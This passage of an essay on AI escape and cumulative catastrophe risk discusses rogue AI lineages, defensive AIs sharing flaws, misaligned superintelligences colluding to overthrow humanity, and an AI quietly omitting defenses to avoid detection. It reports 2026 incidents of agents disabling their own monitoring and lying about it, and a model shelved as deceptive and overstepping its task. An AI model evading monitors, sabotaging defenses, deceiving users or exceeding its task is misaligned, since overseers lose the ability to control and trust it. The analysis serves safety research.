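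What people do during a pause also matters. PauseAI's *Into the endgame* criticizes OpenAI for using its brief halt in July to fix the software flaws its agents had exploited without dealing with the misaligned agents themselves. PauseAI is a campaign group and hardly neutral, but the agents did escape again within days.

### When defenders share the escapee's flaws

If one copy of a model goes rogue because its user told it to, or because it misread a command, the other copies are probably still fine. But if its bad goals came from training, the other copies probably share them, so defenders need different models. Switching to other companies' models may help less than it seems to. Under Kokotajlo's repost of Buterin's essay, the alignment researcher Abram Demski pointed out that even hundreds or thousands of top AI companies would all train their models with similar methods on similar data.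 He added that one AI can come to act like another whose output is in its training data.

To see how much this matters, suppose each company's AI has a 10 percent chance of failing when people need it for defense. In the right-hand column, that 10 percent includes a 2 percent chance of a flaw that all the companies' models share.

| Companies | Chance that all fail, no shared flaw | Chance that all fail, possible shared flaw |
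|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.0% |

If defensive AIs from different companies might share a flaw, adding one from a second company helps a lot, but adding one from a fifth helps very little. It would be better to add a different kind of defender, such as an older model with a long record of good behavior, ordinary security software, or human investigators.

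An escape is also evidence about the defenders. Say there is a 2 percent chance that current training methods give all top models a tendency to escape. If they do, there is a 50 percent chance of an escape in a given year, and if they don't, a 1 percent chance. After one escape, the probability that all the models have the flaw rises from 2 percent to about 50 percent. People would then have the most reason to doubt their AI just when they needed it. (If a thief took the model, the probability would hardly change, since thieves steal well-behaved models too.)

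Flawed defenders could also join the attackers. Lukas Finnveden, another participant in that discussion, thinks that if there are several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one, they will probably be willing and able to overthrow humanity together and split the resources. A commenter called GideonF was less sure, because a misaligned AI might gain more by helping humans defeat its rivals in exchange for, say, 80 percent of all future resources than by sharing them with the other AIs.

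Thane Ruthenis answered that humans couldn't enforce such a deal. In Ruthenis's view, the AI would betray them as soon as they stopped being useful, and any tool it gave them for checking its honesty would have a flaw they couldn't see. Finnveden granted that cooperation among the AIs wasn't certain, but doubted that humanity would credibly offer anyone so much.

In the usual escape, the defenders would be in a much stronger position than this. An escaped AI on a few rented machines has little to offer another AI, and humans can still retrain or switch off their defensive AIs. The evidence from the 2026 incidents is mixed. The message board that Greenblatt investigated shows that large numbers of similar agents can cooperate to break rules. But nothing suggests that the AI Hugging Face used against the intruders held back.

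### Could an AI supply defenses that don't work?

Demski objected mainly to Buterin's plan for hardening the world. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI designs all the defensive technology, and all the best AIs belong to one coalition. If a defense would block their takeover, he argued, these AIs could fail to produce it or produce a poor version.

Tom Davidson questioned whether they could do this without being caught. People might notice that an AI had missed an idea it should have had, and then retrain it, perhaps removing the misalignment. He suggested a test in which the company asks its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately asks human experts for theirs. If the experts come up with a great idea that isn't on the AI's list, that is some evidence of sabotage.

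Kokotajlo thought the AI would easily get away with making a show of funding many defensive projects while leaving out the ones that would stop it. He compared this to OpenAI, which he said could do much more to prevent any company from gaining too much power. Outside experts could list ten good ways to do so, and quite plausibly OpenAI would be doing none of them. Yet hardly anybody treats this as proof of bad intentions, because people disagree about what a responsible company would do.

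Finnveden replied that it depends on who is asking. A few nonprofits couldn't change OpenAI's behavior, but the US government and nearly all of civil society together could, and a company's staff have that kind of power over their own AI. Kokotajlo accepted this for a company in which everybody distrusts the AI, but he had been imagining one whose leaders trust it while a few junior employees worry. Davidson conceded that the company in the scenario probably wouldn't make the effort, and that it was unclear how much his test would help.

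The test is also less likely to catch an AI that leaves out only a few defenses. Suppose human experts have a 30 percent chance of thinking of any particular defense. If the AI leaves out five good ones, the chance that the experts will think of at least one is 83 percent. If it leaves out only one, the chance is 30 percent, and even if they think of it, the omission may look like an honest oversight. Yet a single omission may be enough if it leaves open an easy route to catastrophe.

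People can test some defenses directly, whoever designed them. They can measure how many particles an air filter removes, or attack a patched program to see whether the patch holds. It is much harder to check the work of an AI that searches for escaped copies, because a saboteur would report "no copies found" whether or not the network was clean. Operators could hide harmless test copies and see whether the searcher finds them, though a capable searcher might work out which copies were tests. Untrustworthy AI therefore seems a bigger problem for pursuit than for hardening.

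Eli Lifland, another of the *AI 2027* forecasters, thought humans' ability to learn whether an AI is aligned mattered more than some small company's ability to build an aligned one. Misaligned AIs would have to keep people from discovering a reliable test of alignment, which he thought might seriously constrain systems that were only somewhat superhuman.

### How dependable AI was in 2026

No AI system has yet had to hunt an escaped lineage, so the evidence comes from other kinds of work. A defender would need persistence, since a search might last for weeks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the internal use of a model trained for very long tasks. The model's persistence helped it solve difficult problems but also gave it more opportunities to do things nobody wanted. OpenAI saw failures that its usual tests had missed, so it withdrew access,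 wrote new tests and added monitoring of whole tasks before letting a limited number of people use the model again.

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents doing routine coding work had weakened the systems meant to catch their misbehavior. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards but took ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them. One agent then falsely told its user that it hadn't done so. OpenAI said the behavior could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company had seen agents launch software with monitoring switched off in several cases.

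An agent that is merely overzealous might still hunt an escaped AI diligently, and clearer instructions might fix the problem. An agent with a real tendency to evade monitoring would be a poor choice of defender, and it may already have something in common with the AI it is hunting. Either way, operators who lose their monitoring can't tell whether the search is honest. Nothing suggests that these agents were trying to escape or to help another AI that had.

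A month earlier, OpenAI had decided not to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model was too deceptive and was willing to go beyond its assigned task without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It was meant to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

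So a newer model isn't necessarily more reliable. It is encouraging that OpenAI's tests caught the problem and that the company accepted the delay, which is a clear case of an alignment tax. But defenders can't use a shelved model, and unless OpenAI deletes the weights, somebody could still steal them or the model could still escape.

Defenders would probably work in large teams, and a team can be less careful than any of its members. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, on the same tasks. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their two goals were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and to keep costs down, but it was impossible to meet both.

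With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two slightly older models and no more than 5 for the two weakest. More capable models therefore had larger gaps on this task, but not on a second one, in which the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. There Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17.

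The main cause in the sepsis task was diffusion of responsibility, which is also why bystanders in a crowd may leave it to each other to call an ambulance. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to fix it when they did notice. These three behaviors accounted for 84 percent of the average gap between teams and single agents, but they explained the gap less well in the news task.

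A thousand defensive agents could all make the same mistake, each searching its own part of a network and none checking whether the parts cover the whole network, but nobody has tested this. The experiments used only Claude models, and the agents were building software under conflicting goals, with no opponent. They do show that an operator can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or by testing the team on a different task.

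The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and make one agent responsible for meeting them, with the authority to change anyone's code. Having the agents review each other's work didn't dependably help, and neither did a group chat. It would be sensible for a team hunting an escaped AI to give responsibility for safety to a person, or at least to a model from a different developer, because a safety lead that shares the escaped model's flaws might approve a search that couldn't find it.

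## How the risk adds up over many escapes

Defenders who stop one escaped lineage will probably have to stop another. If every escape has some chance of ending in catastrophe, humanity's chance of surviving them all shrinks each time. That chance can approach zero even if each escape is less dangerous than the one before.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

Let *p*₁ be the probability that the first escape ends in catastrophe, *p*₂ the probability for the second, and so on. If the escapes are independent, the chance of surviving them all is

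survival = (1 − *p*₁)·(1 − *p*₂)·(1 − *p*₃)·…

For a small risk, multiplying by 1 − *p* is almost the same as multiplying by *e*^(−*p*), so

survival ≈ *e*^(−(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + …))

We can therefore add up the risks from each escape instead of multiplying the chances of surviving each one. If the risks total 0.1, the chance of surviving every escape is about 90 percent, and if they total 1, it is about 37 percent. If the total grows without limit, the chance falls toward zero. To prevent that, the risk per escape has to fall fast enough for the total to stay finite, not just keep falling.

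The table shows the chance of survival for three series that all begin with a risk of 1 percent.

| Number of escapes | Risk stays at 1% | Risk falls by a tenth each time | Risk of escape number *n* is 1%/*n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 94% | 97% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 90% | 93% |
| 1 million | Almost 0 | 90% | 87% |
| No limit | 0 | 90% | 0 |

If the risk starts at 1% and falls by a tenth with each escape, the total (1% + 0.9% + 0.81% and so on) never exceeds 10%. If the risk from the *n*th escape is 1%/*n*, the total grows without limit, but so slowly that it would take about 7 × 10²⁹ escapes to reduce the chance of survival to half. Over roughly the first 12,600 escapes, the 1%/*n* series is the safer of the two. Eventual failure can therefore be certain but too remote to matter much in practice, and a finite total can still be dangerously large.

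A repeated risk doesn't have to end in disaster if it shrinks fast enough, though people sometimes assume it must. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* describes an argument for abolishing nuclear weapons that compares the risk of war to repeated coin flips and adds, correctly, that even halving the risk every year would never bring it to zero. But a yearly risk that starts at 1 percent and halves every year adds up to only 2 percent, which leaves about a 98 percent chance that the war never happens.

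### From strength to risk

To connect these series to the margin, we need a rule that turns the strength of the two sides into a probability. A simple one is

*p* = *E*/(*E* + *D*)

where *E* is the escapee's strength and *D* is the defenders'. If they are equally strong, the escape has a 50 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. If the defenders are 99 times stronger, the chance is 1 percent. The formula is purely illustrative. Nobody has fitted it to real escapes, and there is no data to fit it to.

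Long-run survival depends on how *D*/*E* changes from one escape to the next. In each case below, the first escapee faces defenders 99 times stronger than itself.

| How *D*/*E* changes between escapes | Total risk | Chance of surviving every escape |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | About 2% | 98% |
| Grows by 1% | About 100% | 36% |
| Grows by a fixed 99 (99, 198, 297, …) | No limit | 0 |
| Stays the same | No limit | 0 |

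(A total of 100 percent doesn't make catastrophe certain, because it is a sum of separate risks and not a probability.)

If the defenders' advantage grows by any steady percentage with each escape, the total risk is finite, although slow growth still leaves it large. If the advantage instead grows by the same amount each time, the risks follow almost exactly the 1%/*n* series.

New escapes may well belong in the bottom row, because their margin stays the same if models and defenses improve at the same rate. If every new escapee starts at 1 to 1,000, each escape carries a risk of about 0.1 percent. Humanity then has a 90 percent chance of surviving 100 escapes, a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000, and almost no chance of surviving 10,000, however strong the defenders have become by then.

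The numbers depend heavily on the formula. If we square both strengths before comparing them, a ratio of 1 to 1,000 gives a risk of one in a million. If we take square roots instead, it gives 3 percent. But under all three versions, a constant ratio gives a constant risk per escape, and a ratio that keeps doubling gives a finite total risk.

A route to catastrophe with no working defenses would be worse for the defenders than any of these versions, because strong defenses elsewhere wouldn't block it. If every escapee had a one in 10,000 chance of finding such a route, the risk from each escape could never fall below that, and the total would grow without limit as escapes continued.

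### When escapes become more common

The risk in a given year depends on both the number of escapes and how dangerous each one is. If the risk per escape falls by 30 percent each year while the number of escapes doubles, the yearly risk rises by about 40 percent (0.7 × 2 = 1.4).

In the next table, the first year has one escape with a 1 percent risk, and the risk per escape falls by 30 percent every year.

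| Yearly growth in the number of escapes | Change in yearly risk | Survival after 10 years | Survival with no time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −30% | 97% | 97% |
| 20% | −16% | 95% | 94% |
| 40% | −2% | 91% | 61% |
| 100% | +40% | 50% | 0 |

In the bottom row, an escape in the tenth year is about 25 times less dangerous than the first. But 512 escapes happen that year, and together they have a 19 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Someone who looked only at the risk from each escape would wrongly conclude that the world was becoming much safer.

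There were no known full escapes by December 2026, so nobody can say how fast the number will grow. The number would presumably rise if more developers had top models, or if existing developers ran more agents with the same security. Better security could keep it low even as AI use spreads.

The same multiplication applies to limits on risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) discusses the AI Futures Project's example of a cap on existential risk of 1 percent per company per month. Over a year, one company at the cap would have about an 11 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. With five companies at the cap and independent risks, the chance would be about 45 percent. Unless somebody keeps lowering the cap, the monthly risks can also add up without limit.

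### Lineages that stay at large

So far we have assumed that each escape either causes a catastrophe or ends before the next one begins. But a lineage of escaped AIs that nobody has found remains dangerous every year it survives.

Gan uses philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state hazard and step hazard. State hazard is the danger from a model that already exists, and it builds up for as long as the model is around. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger model. A hidden lineage adds something like state hazard, which continues even if no other AI ever escapes.

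Suppose one system escapes every year, and each lineage at large has a 0.5 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The total risk then depends on how many lineages defenders can eliminate.

| Share of lineages eliminated each year | Number at large in the long run | Chance of surviving 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 90% |
| Half | 2 | 83% |
| A tenth | 10 | 55% |
| None | Keeps growing | 35% |

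If new escapes stopped after those 20 years, defenders who eliminated half the lineages each year would face only about 1 percent more risk in total. Defenders who eliminated none would still face 20 lineages, with a combined risk of almost 10 percent every year.

However, a lineage can survive indefinitely and still add only a limited amount of risk if it keeps falling further behind its pursuers. If its yearly risk starts at 0.5 percent and falls by 30 percent a year, the total stays below 1.7 percent, however long it hides. This is the best case for the stronger-defenders view. If the lineage can overtake its pursuers, its yearly risk rises instead.

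Gan explains that slowing AI development spreads the same advances over more months, which adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. A complete pause removes step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues. The benefit of either comes from how people use the extra time. In Gan's scenario, which relies on the AI Futures Project's judgments, development at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. That chance can fall to 8 percent if a developer first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows the usual development path, provided the research is fairly productive. Nobody has measured how productive it is.

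The risks from different escapes also can't be treated as independent if people don't know how dangerous escapes are. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that every escape has a 2 percent risk and a 50 percent chance that escapes are harmless. The average risk is 1 percent, but the chance of surviving 100 escapes is 57 percent, compared with 37 percent if each one independently had a 1 percent risk. As the number of escapes grows without limit, the chance of surviving them all approaches 50 percent instead of zero. Uncertainty about whether all the defenders share a flaw has a similar effect, because such a flaw would make every escape more dangerous.

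Each escape without a catastrophe would also be evidence that escapes are not dangerous. In this example, 100 such escapes would reduce the probability that escapes are dangerous from 50 percent to 12 percent. But that evidence would go out of date as models changed.

### Can humanity's total risk stay finite?

Philosophers and economists have asked the same question about existential risk in general, meaning the risk of human extinction or some other permanent destruction of humanity's potential. In *The Precipice*, quoted in *what is existential security*, the philosopher Toby Ord says humanity needs to reach existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". If the risk stayed at 1 percent per century, we would last another 100 centuries on average, which is only 5 percent of the time humans have already survived. If it started at 1 percent but fell by a tenth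 every century, we would have a better than 90 percent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

Ord thinks a continuing decline may be easier than it sounds. An institution that manages risks well can protect many later centuries, so the risk may fall even if people's efforts don't increase. New dangers may also stop appearing if technology reaches a limit. For example, if AI models stopped becoming more capable while people kept strengthening the world's defenses, each new escaped AI would have a lower chance of success than the last.

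According to the post about Ord's idea, a constant risk can be acceptable if it is tiny and something else eventually ends human history. For example, a risk of one in 100 trillion per year would total about 1 percent over a trillion years.

Ord describes the decline that humanity needs, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, offer a reason to expect one. In their main model, the hazard rate, or risk per unit of time, is

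*δ* = *c*·*A*^*α*·*x*^*β*

Here *A* is the level of technology, *x* is the share of possible consumption that people keep instead of giving it up for safety, and *c* is a constant. Better technology raises the hazard if *x* stays the same. But it also makes people richer, and they become willing to give up more for safety because extra consumption matters less to them. The hazard first rises and then falls, in what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve. (The original Kuznets curve describes inequality that rises and then falls as a country grows richer.)

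Whether it falls fast enough depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The possible outcomes closely match the three series at the start of this section.

| Value of *γ* | Hazard in the long run | Chance of lasting survival |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Constant | 0 |
| Exactly 1 | Falls in proportion to 1/time | 0 |
| Above 1 | Falls exponentially | Above 0 |

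Trammell and Aschenbrenner take 1.5 as a central estimate from other economic research. In an illustrative simulation with a hazard of 0.1 percent per year today, the hazard starts to fall after about 25 years, and the chance of lasting survival is about 65 percent.

They conclude that faster technological progress usually lowers total risk, because civilization spends less time at each dangerous stage. In the simulation, jumping ahead by ten years raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Permanent stagnation makes catastrophe certain, because the hazard stays above zero forever.

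This argument is weaker when the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than from having them. Stopping progress completely is then safest, and speeding it up can raise or lower the total risk. New escapes are partly this kind of danger, since each new model could escape. A later version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) concludes that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero and could easily be high. A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) adds that this rate may be finite, because increasing the number of dangerous experiments run at once can raise the risk more than proportionally.

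Faster progress can also be fatal if safety doesn't speed up with it. Suppose the hazard at time *t* is the level of technology multiplied by 1/(1 + *t*)², a factor that shrinks as safety improves. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that the total risk is finite if technology grows more slowly than 1 + *t*, but infinite if it grows faster. Many defenses against escaped AI don't speed up with AI progress, because owners install patches and air filters at their own pace.

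*Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2019) presents an earlier and in some ways more pessimistic model, in which the hazard rises with consumption raised to the power *ε* and falls with safety spending raised to the power *β*. With Aschenbrenner's illustrative values of 0.4 and 0.3, safety spending has to grow about 2.5-fold whenever consumption doubles to keep the hazard constant. If *ε* is large enough compared with *β*, catastrophe is inevitable whatever society does, and Aschenbrenner found this case "surprisingly possible".

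The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that existential risk will fall so far. *High risk, low reward* criticizes the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now but will drop to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. His argument is mainly about the value of reducing risk. If the risk stayed at 20 percent per century, humanity could expect only four more centuries, so preventing a catastrophe now would postpone the end only a little.

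Thorstad argues that reducing risk is astronomically valuable only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is extremely low. Suppose the risk is 20 percent per century for two centuries and 0.1 percent per century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 percent, is then worth as much as 16 centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries instead, the same cut is worth only a tenth of a century, because humanity will almost certainly die out before the period ends.

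Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting existential risk to fall so far unconvincing. Carl Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but they give few details of how this would reduce risk by the huge factor required. Thorstad considers Aschenbrenner's 2019 model one of the better arguments, but objects that it treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas people who think existential risk is high mostly worry about AI and engineered diseases, which depend on technology. Safety research can also create risks. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also send one toward it.

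Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their 2024 model answers this criticism, and it does make the hazard depend directly on technology. But it doesn't answer Thorstad's other objection, that governments may not spend the right amount on safety. Safety benefits every country, so each would rather let the others pay, and politicians have short election cycles. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad enough policy could overturn their conclusions.

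Competition could have the same effect. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* points out that countries may build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, however rich they become. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that a lack of coordination could prevent the hazard from declining. It also tries formulas in which the hazard rises with consumption, either without limit or toward a ceiling. In both cases, if consumption keeps growing, the total hazard over time is infinite and there is no chance of surviving indefinitely.

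Thorstad leaves open one other way for the time of perils to end. Advanced AI might put civilization under the control of a single entity capable of managing existential risks. He considers the questions this raises about AI too difficult to settle in one paper.
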